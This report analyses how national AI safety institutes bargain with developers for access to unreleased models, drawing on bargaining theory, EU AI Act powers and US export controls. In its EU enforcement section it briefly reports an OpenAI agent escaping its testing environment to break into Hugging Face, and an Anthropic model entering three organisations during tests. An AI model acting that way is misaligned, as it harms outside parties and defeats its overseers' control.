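# Joint and separate bargaining by national AI safety institutes for access to developers' models

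## The institutes and how they obtain access to unreleased models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers to the public, such as an ability to help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Britain founded one of the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By the autumn of 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its most recent agreements with companies use the name CAISI. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of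 the British institute's budget.

Most of these bodies produce evidence about models but cannot license a model or stop a company from releasing it. In Britain, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute shares test findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, and the findings help the companies strengthen safeguards and decide how to deploy a model. In the United States, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026 by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets the testers measure what the model can do as well as how well it refuses.

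### Why before release, and why by consent

A finding is most useful before release, when the developer can still add a safeguard, hold back a feature or postpone the launch. After release, customers have the model, including any who mean harm. If the company has also published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which anyone can then download and run), it cannot recall them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models.

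Companies test their own models, but the AI Security Institute argued in its early work for a government tester as well, because states know things about weapons and hostile actors that companies do not. At least one developer agrees. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told reporters that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only government bodies hold.

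Release may be a less natural dividing line than it used to be. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) places some of the risk in the model's development, before release. If that is right, a test in the last few weeks before launch comes late for some purposes.

Once a model is on sale, an institute can test it by opening an account, as anyone can. Before that, the only copies are on machines that the developer controls, so an institute needs either the developer's permission or a law that overrides a refusal. AISI has no such law and depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among CAISI's tasks. The main exception is the European Commission, which has powers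 over developers under the EU's AI Act.

Even when a developer is willing to share a model, an institute may also need the consent of the developer's home government, whatever its agreement with the developer provides. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed when Washington dropped the request, after 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) covers the reversal.

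### The Network

Ten governments and government bodies belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Its *Mission Statement* (2024) dates the launch to 21 November 2024, in San Francisco, and lists institutes or equivalent offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership did not require a working institute, and Australia's was still "being established" in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

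The founders described the Network as a forum for technical expertise and gave it four areas of work: research, common practice in testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The item on testing allows for joint exercises and for members to share results from their domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". That phrase or "where appropriate" appears in all four items, which indicates how little the members committed to do.

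In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (9 December) attributes the new name to evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. It does not mention the most visible change, the removal of the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their names earlier that year. Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. The members do not all want the same things from the group. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian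 influence.

The Network has never announced an access agreement with a developer. A confidential agreement is conceivable, but there is no sign of one. Neither the Network's founding statement nor its announcements in December 2025 and February 2026 mention negotiating with companies. By the summer of 2026, when the members met in Seoul, they had finished their first best-practice guide. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full capability. These topics all concern what to do with a model once an institute has it. Microsoft has spoken of working with the Network, but according to ITPro the plan was to share testing priorities and methods, which would not give the institutes access to models.

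### Who has signed with whom

Developers have signed with governments one at a time. The US institute was first, signing separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, as described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI later renegotiated both and added three more companies in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the older partnerships at that time as "ongoing", under updated memoranda.

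The British agreements are harder to document because the technology department, DSIT, is the party to the published memoranda, not the institute. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) both refer to the company's existing partnership with AISI but don't give its date or terms. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) was published in December 2025. On the same day, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with AISI to test its most capable models since November 2023, which suggests that such arrangements can run for about two years before anything appears in public. The institute itself announced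 a partnership with Microsoft in *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. ITPro reports that Google and xAI are also part of that deal, but the institute's announcement names only Microsoft.

Two other members of the Network, Japan and Australia, have signed memoranda with Anthropic. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) ("We have signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic") announced an agreement to exchange information on evaluation methods, and the published summary does not mention access to models. Anthropic (2026) announced Australia's memorandum, and the Australian Government (2026) published the text a day later.

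| Date | Government side | Developer | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic and OpenAI, one memorandum each | NIST |
| 13 February 2025 | UK (DSIT) | Anthropic | UK government |
| 21 July 2025 (published) | UK (DSIT) | OpenAI | UK government |
| 29 October 2025 | Japan AI Safety Institute | Anthropic | Japan AISI |
| 11 December 2025 (published) | UK (DSIT) | Google DeepMind | UK government |
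| 31 March 2026 | Australian Government | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 5 May 2026 | UK AISI | Microsoft | AI Security Institute |

No agreement in the table involves more than one government. The two May 2026 entries come closest, because CAISI and AISI announced their agreements with Microsoft on the same day. The timing was evidently coordinated, but there is no published evidence that the terms were.

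### Four ways to bargain

In an invented case, a developer called Halden plans to release a model in six weeks, and three institutes want to test it first. Institute A is large and employs cyber specialists with security clearances. Institute B is smaller and good at biology. Institute C is new and has a handful of staff. Each wants a three-week access window, the period in which the developer lets an institute test the model.

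Under separate bargaining, each institute negotiates its own agreement without coordinating terms with the others. Halden wants A's cyber testing, so it gives A the full three weeks. It gives B one week and tells C to wait for launch day. The institutes get four weeks of testing in all, and C may never learn what A got. As far as outsiders can tell, every agreement in the table came about this way.

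Under coordinated bargaining, the institutes first agree on common minimum terms and then sign their own agreements. Suppose the minimum is two weeks of access and a right to publish. A signs for three weeks as before. B now turns down one week, and Halden, which wants the biology tests, raises its offer to two. C also asks for two weeks, but Halden refuses, so C gets no access while A and B go ahead. Total access rises to five weeks, but C is no better off, because the common minimum limits what each institute will accept and does not oblige A to give up its own agreement on C's behalf.

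In joint bargaining, the three institutes negotiate a single agreement and accept or refuse it together, so Halden can no longer shut out C without losing A. If they settle on two weeks each, the total is six, the highest so far, but A gets one week less than the three it could have had alone. If the talks collapsed, A would lose all three weeks.

With delegated access, A negotiates for itself, gets its three weeks, and shares either the model or its test results with B and C. B can run its own biology tests if A shares the model, but if A shares only results, B can see only what A chose to measure. Either way, B and C depend on what Halden permits A to share and on what A then decides to share. In a real example of this form, the British and American institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, signed an agreement to test models jointly and share model access (AI Security Institute,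 *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). However, an agreement between two institutes does not by itself bind the company that owns the model.

Joint bargaining and delegated access both create a shared channel, meaning a single agreement, contact point or lead institute through which several institutes get access to models. Coordinated bargaining keeps three separate agreements, so if one lapses, the other two remain in force.

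Joint testing is separate from all four. A, B and C could together test a model that Halden already sells, without negotiating with anyone. They could also bargain jointly for access and then test separately. The Network's members have tested models together without any known joint agreement on access to unreleased ones. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one such exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages.

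### Leverage and independence

Negotiating together may get institutes better access to unreleased models, but it may also reduce their independence. Both "better access" and "independence" need definitions.

Leverage is an institute's ability to obtain access that the developer would not otherwise have given. This access can be earlier (more time before launch, or a look at the model during development), longer, or deeper (such as a version without safeguards). More of one can make up for less of another. A's cyber team might well learn more from one week with the safeguards removed than from three weeks with them in place.

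An institute can get good access without having leverage. AISI tested unreleased models for years with no legal power and no joint agreement, perhaps because the companies found the tests useful. Judging whether joint bargaining helps would require comparing the access an institute gets in a group with what it would have got alone, and nobody can observe both. No joint agreement is on record, so the case for or against joint bargaining has to rest on bargaining theory and on the experience of institutes that negotiated separately.

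Independence is an institute's freedom to choose its tests, reach its own findings and publish them. An independent institute can still withhold some material, as long as it makes that decision itself. Canada's institute, writing for the Network, argued for as much transparency as possible but defended "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold material such as datasets on biological or cyber weapons.

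Institutes have reason to worry about governments as well as developers. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story on ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that the government had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the center's findings could be altered or muted, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and money. An institute that had relied on CAISI's published results would have lost them, even though no developer's contract was involved.

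Suppose Halden offers all three institutes two weeks of access, on condition that they publish a single report whose wording all three must approve. C gains access it could not have won alone. A, which could have published whatever it found, now needs the consent of B and C to publish anything.

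## Assessing the bargaining position of institutes and developers

Halden can refuse every institute that asks. The access it agrees to give depends on what it expects to gain from government testing, how much of a burden the testing will be, and what would happen if it refused.

### What testing is worth to a developer

The most obvious gain for a developer is that a government team may catch a dangerous flaw the company has missed. Its safety claims are also easier to believe when someone outside the company has checked them. That credibility has recently become more useful in Europe. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on the questions EU officials have been sending to developers, which include questions about "external evaluation". A developer that has let an institute test its models can say so in its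 answer.

Developers also value a government's goodwill, because the government that tests their models may also be a customer. They benefit politically too, since ministers have less reason to make testing compulsory as long as voluntary testing seems to work.

Against this, the developer's engineers must spend time preparing a version without safeguards, setting up accounts and answering the testers' questions, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. Testing can also delay the launch, and even a short delay will matter to a company under competitive pressure. In an interview reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) ("EU wants clarity from OpenAI and Anthropic on AI risks"), Virkkunen described fierce competition and a clear danger that companies will release products they have not tested enough.

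Sharing an unguarded model also risks leaks, since each institute with access is one more place from which secrets could escape. A bad test result is a further risk. Virkkunen also said in the interview that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If officials think that way, an alarming result could stop Halden from launching the model, when it had expected only to pay for a repair.

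These gains and costs grow at different rates as more institutes join. The first government's approval supplies most of the credibility, and a second government's adds a little. A second institute's findings repeat the first's unless the two look at different things. The developer's staff time roughly doubles with a second institute. An institute's marginal contribution is the value it adds to what the developer already gets from the others, and it can be negative. When Halden told C to wait for launch day, it may simply have judged that the findings of a handful of new staff would not be worth the engineers' time.

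### How a bargain divides the gain

The standard account of bargaining comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each party has a fallback, or disagreement point, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. Nash set out a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, for example that no other deal would make both parties better off, and that parties in identical positions get the same. The only settlement that meets them all is the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If the parties can shift value freely between them, each gets its fallback plus half of what the agreement adds.

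Suppose testing is worth 12 to Halden and an institute gets nothing without a deal. The agreement adds 12, so each side gets 6. Halden provides the institute's share through access instead of money. It grants a longer testing window, a version of the model without safeguards or a right to publish, until those terms have reduced its own gain from 12 to 6.

If the institute's fallback were to test after release and learn something worth 2, the agreement would add only 10, and the institute would get its 2 plus half of 10, or 7. If instead a refusal would leave Halden 2 worse off through bad press, the agreement would add 14, and the institute would again get 7. Improving its own fallback therefore helps the institute as much as worsening Halden's by the same amount. But a threat that would hurt both sides equally achieves nothing. If a public quarrel would leave each side 2 worse off, the agreement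 would add 16, and the institute would get 8 minus 2, which is the original 6.

### The economics of merged buyers

Economists have studied whether buyers get better terms from a supplier when they merge. It depends on their marginal contributions.

Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky published two papers on joint and separate bargaining in 1988. *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* shows that when firms bargain with suppliers over input prices, a merger's effect on those bargains can work against the usual motive for merging, which is to reduce competition. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* is closer to the institutes' situation. It considers two groups of workers who face one employer. If the employer can easily replace one group with the other, the workers do better in a single union, because the employer can no longer use one group as an alternative to the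 other. They get more from two separate unions if the employer needs both groups, because either union can stop production.

Tasneem Chipty and Christopher Snyder tested the idea on American cable television in *The Role of Firm Size in Bilateral Bargaining* (1999). Cable operators buy programmes from suppliers, who also earn money from advertising. Operators gain bargaining power by merging if each additional operator adds less to a supplier's surplus than the one before, and lose it if each adds more. Chipty and Snyder's estimates suggested that merging reduced operators' bargaining power, and they concluded that the operators had probably merged to become more efficient.

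Roman Inderst and Christian Wey extended the analysis to markets with several suppliers and several retailers in *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries* (2003). They found that retailers should merge when suppliers' unit costs rise with output. A small retailer bargains over the last units a supplier makes, which cost the most to produce, while a merged retailer also bargains over units that cost less.

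None of these economists wrote about government testers. This section applies their results to AI institutes without support from a published source, and the numbers that follow are invented.

### A worked example

Institutes D and E both have strong cyber teams. Testing by either one is worth 10 to Halden, but testing by both is worth only 12, because E mostly finds what D has already found.

If the institutes bargain separately, and both parties in each negotiation expect the other institute to sign, D's signature adds only 2. D and Halden split that equally, so D gets 1, and E gets 1 for the same reason. The institutes get 2 in total and Halden keeps 10. If they bargain jointly, Halden would lose the whole 12 if they refused, so they get 6 in total. The institutes get more because Halden can no longer tell each one that the other's signature is enough.

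Now suppose the institutes depend on each other. D knows which information would help someone make a biological weapon, and E has a laboratory that can check whether the model's instructions would work. Testing by one institute is worth 2, and testing by both is worth 12. If they bargain separately, each adds 10 and gets half of that, so they get 10 in total. A joint deal still gives them 6. They lose 4 by joining because they have one chance to block the deal instead of two.

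In general, suppose one institute's testing is worth v and both institutes' testing is worth V. If they bargain separately, each institute adds V − v and gets half of it, so together they get V − v. If they bargain jointly, they get V/2. The joint deal is better for them when V/2 is greater than V − v, which means v is greater than V/2, or one institute's testing alone is worth more than half of what both are worth.

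| One institute's testing | Both institutes' testing | Total from separate deals | Joint deal | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 6 | −4 |

If the institutes are unequal, joining helps when their work overlaps, so that their separate values add up to more than the value of both together. Institutes can estimate the overlap by comparing their findings on a model they have both tested. Suppose D found 20 serious flaws and E found 15, and 12 flaws were on both lists. They found 23 different flaws between them, well short of 35, so they overlap a lot and should consider joining. Counting flaws is crude, because one bad flaw may matter more than ten small ones and because the count leaves out credibility.

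The weakness in the calculation for separate deals is that it assumes each negotiation goes ahead as if the other were certain to succeed. If one institute's testing were worth nothing without the other's, D and E would get 6 each and Halden would get nothing, so Halden would have little reason to negotiate. Inderst and Wey divided the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could come together. Under that rule, separate deals give D and E together about 4.7 in the 10-and-12 case (up from 2) and about 7.3 in the 2-and-12 case (down from 10), while the joint deal still gives them 6. The difference between joint and separate deals is smaller, but the condition for joining is the same.

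### When one institute signs first

In these examples, D and E signed at the same time. Real agreements have come one by one, and the American institute signed the earliest ones on record. If D signs before E arrives in the 10-and-12 case, Halden already has testing worth 10, so E can offer only the remaining 2 and gets 1.

D's share depends on whether Halden expected to bargain with E next. If Halden thought D was the only tester available, they split 10 evenly and D got 5. If Halden knew about E, it also knew that it could turn D down, split 10 with E and keep 5. If it reached a deal with D as well, it would have 11 before paying D, which is the total of 12 less 1 for E. D therefore added 6, the difference between 11 and 5, and got half of it, 3.

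In either case, D has little reason to join E afterwards. An equal share of the joint deal is 3, which is no better than what D got by going first and possibly much worse, so E would have to offer D more than half.

The American institute may be in D's position. It signed early, it is in the developers' home country, and it has completed dozens of evaluations. If its tests already give developers most of what they want from government, a front of other institutes (a group that bargains jointly) would be bargaining over what is left. Such a front can be worth forming and still be weak. Suppose there is a third institute, F, much like the others, and testing by all three is worth 13. D has signed. If E and F bargain separately, each adds 1 and gets 0.5. If they form a front, they add 3 and get 1.5, which is 50% more than their separate total but far less than the 6.5 that all three could have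 had together.

A front would be strong if its members did tests that the US institute does not do. If D's testing were worth only 4 and E and F brought the total to 13, the front would bargain over 9 and get 4.5. The British institute is the most likely to do such tests because its budget is much larger. A front would also gain if developers started to get less from CAISI. A tester that publishes nothing cannot do much for a developer's reputation, so CAISI's reported silence may have made a public verdict from another tester more valuable. This would not help if the US government objected, as it did to AISI's testing in September 2026.

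### What the model leaves out

Access is harder to divide than it looks from the numbers. Two weeks with a model are useful to a cyber team but may not be to a biology team, and D cannot give F half a week's worth of what it learns. If E needs to offer D something to join, it may have nothing D wants.

A larger problem is that the model measures testing only by its value to Halden. An institute works for the public, and the test that matters most to the public may be the one that Halden least wants. If an institute's leverage comes from being useful to developers, it has an incentive to find fixable flaws and avoid embarrassing ones. An institute worried about its next invitation could drift into doing this without anyone ordering it, and the model would count the drift as an improvement in the institute's bargaining position.

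An institute that badly needs access is also in a weaker bargaining position than the examples imply, because it loses more if talks fail. A young institute that has promised its minister a first test of an unreleased model may accept almost any terms.

The analysis also leaves out time and rival developers. Halden will have another model in a few months, so either side may give way now to keep the relationship, or hold firm to set a precedent. Halden will also find it harder to refuse if its competitors have agreed. And a joint agreement may take less work to run than several separate ones, since engineers can prepare one version of the model and answer one set of questions. That would be the sort of efficiency gain Chipty and Snyder suspected in cable television, and it could justify a joint deal even when the bargaining arithmetic does not.

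Finally, nobody knows the numbers. Halden has a fair idea of what a test is worth to it and every reason to understate it.

### What institutes can do if a developer refuses

Every institute can fall back on **testing the model after release**. This is a weak fallback, because the model's safeguards are on and the company's terms of use may forbid the attacks a tester wants to try. (The safeguards are much less of an obstacle if the developer has published the weights.) If the institute shares what it finds, Halden also gets the findings without an agreement, only later, which makes it easier for Halden to refuse. Suppose the later test would be worth 2 to the institute and 4 to Halden. The agreement then adds 6 instead of 12. If the two sides split that gain equally, the institute gets 5 in total, compared with 6 if neither side had a fallback.

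An institute can publicise Halden's refusal to give it access. This is easy to do once, but AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, and a company that has been embarrassed may give its next model to a more discreet institute. Carrying out the threat might then harm the institute as much as Halden, in which case the threat would add nothing to its bargaining power. A group of institutes could do this more safely than one, because Halden could not turn to a more discreet member. But the group would have to agree, and a government that hopes Halden will build a data centre in its country may not want to sign. The institutes would also need to be sure that the refusal was Halden's decision and not its government's.

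A government could refuse to buy any model that its institute had not tested, and several governments could do so together, just as some already buy medicines jointly. But an institute does not control that budget, and the ministry that does may want the model badly. If only a few companies make models that good, the boycott will hurt the ministry's staff before it hurts Halden. The threat to stop buying is most credible from a very large buyer with an acceptable alternative.

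The European Commission already has a law in force that it can use in bargaining. Most governments could at best threaten to pass one, and a developer can reasonably discount a threat that takes years to carry out.

### The EU's powers over developers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those whose models could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk"). The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

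The European Commission has two main investigative powers under the EU AI Act. *Article 91* allows it to demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The demand must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and the developer risks a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer. *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself, either when documents have not settled whether the developer is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. A developer that withholds access also risks a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT.

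The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists forms of access that include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to view and change the system's internal state while it runs. The Commission may ask for everything the developer's employees can see. It may also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. An institute that relies on a developer's consent has to bargain for each of these things, and the developer could reasonably object to most of them.

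The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, and national institutes might gain access to models this way. However, an institute's voluntary agreements with developers could count against it, because the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other developer, in the previous 12 months. Experts must also keep what they learn confidential, so the Commission could not simply share a model among the Network's members.

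Capacity is another limit. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers began, including just over 40 in its safety unit. Virkkunen said at the time that information requests and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory".

The Office started with information requests. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the first formal ones were dated 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices") reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Inside IT reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens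 AI providers with model recall"), quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into three organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the Euronews story, the AI Office judged these insufficient and used its powers to request information. It is unclear whether these requests were new or part of the August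 round. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates them to October, but Virkkunen had named both companies as recipients a few days before Euronews did.

In November the Commission went further and asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the replies. None of these reports describes the AI Office using Article 92 to test a model.

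### Whether the powers reach unreleased models

The AI Act does not make clear whether the Commission can evaluate models before release. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, when the powers took effect, that it could. Article 92 does not mention release, but Article 2(8), which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes in its analysis, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act until a model goes on the market or into service. A model in its last weeks of testing before launch seems to fit that description well.

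Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. A Commission official largely agreed, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That may be right, and the Commission could then act after an accident, but it still could not test Halden's model in the ordinary run-up to a launch.

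There are arguments for a wider reading. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies to notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, which can be well before release. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run. So the Commission may learn that a model is coming and can take an interest in how the developer built it, but neither gives it a right to test the model before it goes on sale.

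The better argument concerns models that a company is already using. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that developers often use a model in-house before they sell it; OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If "service" includes use by the company's own staff, many unreleased models are already covered. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The preamble also exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo treats the question as open. A developer whose engineers write code with an unreleased model would probably call this development,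 and it is hard to see where the line between development and service would fall.

The July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market in an emergency, and this power must sometimes cover models that are not yet on the market. But the Commission first needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, which again raises the question of whether the Act applied at all.

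So the Commission probably has no general right to test a model before release, and the best evidence for this is its own official's statement. Even on the wider reading, the AI Office would have to consult the Board, issue a decision and set a deadline, and Halden's six weeks might be over before the testers got access.

The powers still affect what Halden can expect if it refuses. Soon after launch, it may face a demand for its weights and hosting systems, with a fine if it does not comply. Three weeks of voluntary testing may seem a small burden by comparison. Halden could avoid the demand by keeping the model off the European market or delay it by releasing the model there late, but it would lose sales.

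The Commission is less certain to strengthen a joint front. Its powers make refusal worse for Halden, but a finding shared with a regulator could become evidence against the company, which makes testing less attractive. Suppose the Commission's presence makes refusing worse by 4 and lowers the value of testing from 12 to 8. The two changes cancel out, so the agreement still adds 12 and the institutes still get 6.

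## Finding out what the developer's home government allows

The US government is not a party to the agreements between foreign governments and American developers, but it restricted foreign access to new models twice in 2026, with a binding order in June and a request in September.

### The June order

In early June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against dangerous work such as hacking. Mythos 5 had looser safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted partners. AISI had helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, alongside the US government and private testers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

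On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred every foreign national from both models. It applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The law firm knew of no earlier US use of export controls in this way.

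The government gave Anthropic no detailed reason for the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but its own review found that the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process. It complied with the order, although it did not think the order met that standard.

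Britain, Japan and Australia all had memoranda with Anthropic, but no agreement with the company could have helped, because a promise to a foreign government does not entitle a company to break the law at home.

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. US officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply to the whole world than to Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

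They were roughly right. On 26 June Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, once Anthropic had a way to verify users' nationality (SC Magazine UK, *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*). Neither step singled out Britain.

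### ENISA's three-month wait

The order also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Anthropic had earlier given a version called Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, and that a few of them, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept it throughout. Constantin concluded that the export rule, rather than merit, had decided who kept access.

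ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 10 September. The EU's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, announced that the agency was testing the model after "constructive engagement" with Anthropic (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

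This was a limited success, because ENISA was testing a model that had already been released. Mythos 5 was three months old, and Anthropic had released its successor nine days earlier. It is also unclear whether the deal came from the Commission's powers under the AI Act, which had taken effect in August, or from talks with the company, which Regnier credited. It is not known whether Anthropic needed the US government's agreement, but it probably sought it, because it said at the time that it was coordinating its plans for foreign access with that government.

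### The American claim to go first

On 2 June, ten days before the export directive, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

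The order also provided for an exclusive US government preview of "covered models" before any other "trusted partner" saw them, as the defence think tank RUSI explains in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A classified threshold determines which models are covered, so a foreign institute cannot work out for itself whether the order applies to the model it wants to test.

In early August, the White House finished the testing framework that the order had called for, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and companies are free to decline them. An official said talks on next steps were under way. It is unclear whether the finished framework kept the 30 days.

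Even a voluntary 30-day preview for the US government could leave other institutes too little time. Halden plans to launch in six weeks (42 days). If the US government has the model to itself for the first 30 days, 12 are left, and institutes A, B and C each want three weeks. They could not get even the two-week minimum from the earlier example unless Halden delayed its launch or gave them the model before the American review ended. They might get more time if the American review only had to start slightly before theirs and the two could then overlap. An institute would need to know which reading Halden's government intended before it asked for anything.

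### Whom to ask

The obvious office to ask is CAISI, which NIST describes as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. CAISI can test a model and tell a foreign colleague how the work is going, but it cannot promise that another part of the government will not intervene. Other parts of the government made the decisions of 2026. The Commerce Department, to which NIST and CAISI belong, issued the June directive. Later that month, OpenAI paused the general release of its GPT-5.6 model at the White House's request and limited it to a handful of approved American organisations. It did so in consultation with the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

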